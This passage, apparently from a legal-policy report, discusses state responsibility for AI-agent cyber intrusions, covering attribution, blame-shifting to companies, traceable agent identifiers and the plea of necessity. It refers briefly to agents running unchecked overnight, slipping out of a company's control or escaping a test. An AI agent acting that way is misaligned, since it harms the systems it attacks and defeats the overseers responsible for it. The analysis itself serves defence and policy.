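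A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, an excuse that the incidents of 2026 made more believable. The excuse would not help much if investigators traced the agent to an intelligence service, since Article 4 would make the intrusion the state's act and the lack of intent would matter only for some obligations. It would be more effective if the government blamed a private company on its territory. The victim could then ask to see the company's instructions to the agent and compare them with its own logs of the intrusion. A refusal would be suspicious but would not shift the burden of proof.

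During the incident, the victim should begin with measures that are lawful regardless of who is responsible. It can disconnect the system, block the traffic, preserve its logs, and contact the AI company and its home government. These steps would have been enough in the Medicare case. They require people to be reachable on both sides, and an email to a public inbox that staff check once a day may not be read in time to stop an agent that runs overnight.

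Srinivasan recommends that policymakers require infrastructure for tracing agents to the people behind them. Companies could, for example, attach a verifiable identifier to their agents' traffic. This would help most with accidents, because a company that has lost control of an agent usually wants the victim to contact it. A hostile intelligence service would remove the identifier or use one stolen from a company, so investigators could not establish who was behind an attack just by checking for an identifier.

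If disconnecting the system is not enough and lives are at risk, the victim state may not have time to identify the attacker. It could then invoke the plea of necessity, if it met the strict conditions. For example, a government whose hospitals were about to lose power might disable the foreign servers behind the attack without first determining whether the agent belonged to an army or had escaped from a company's test.
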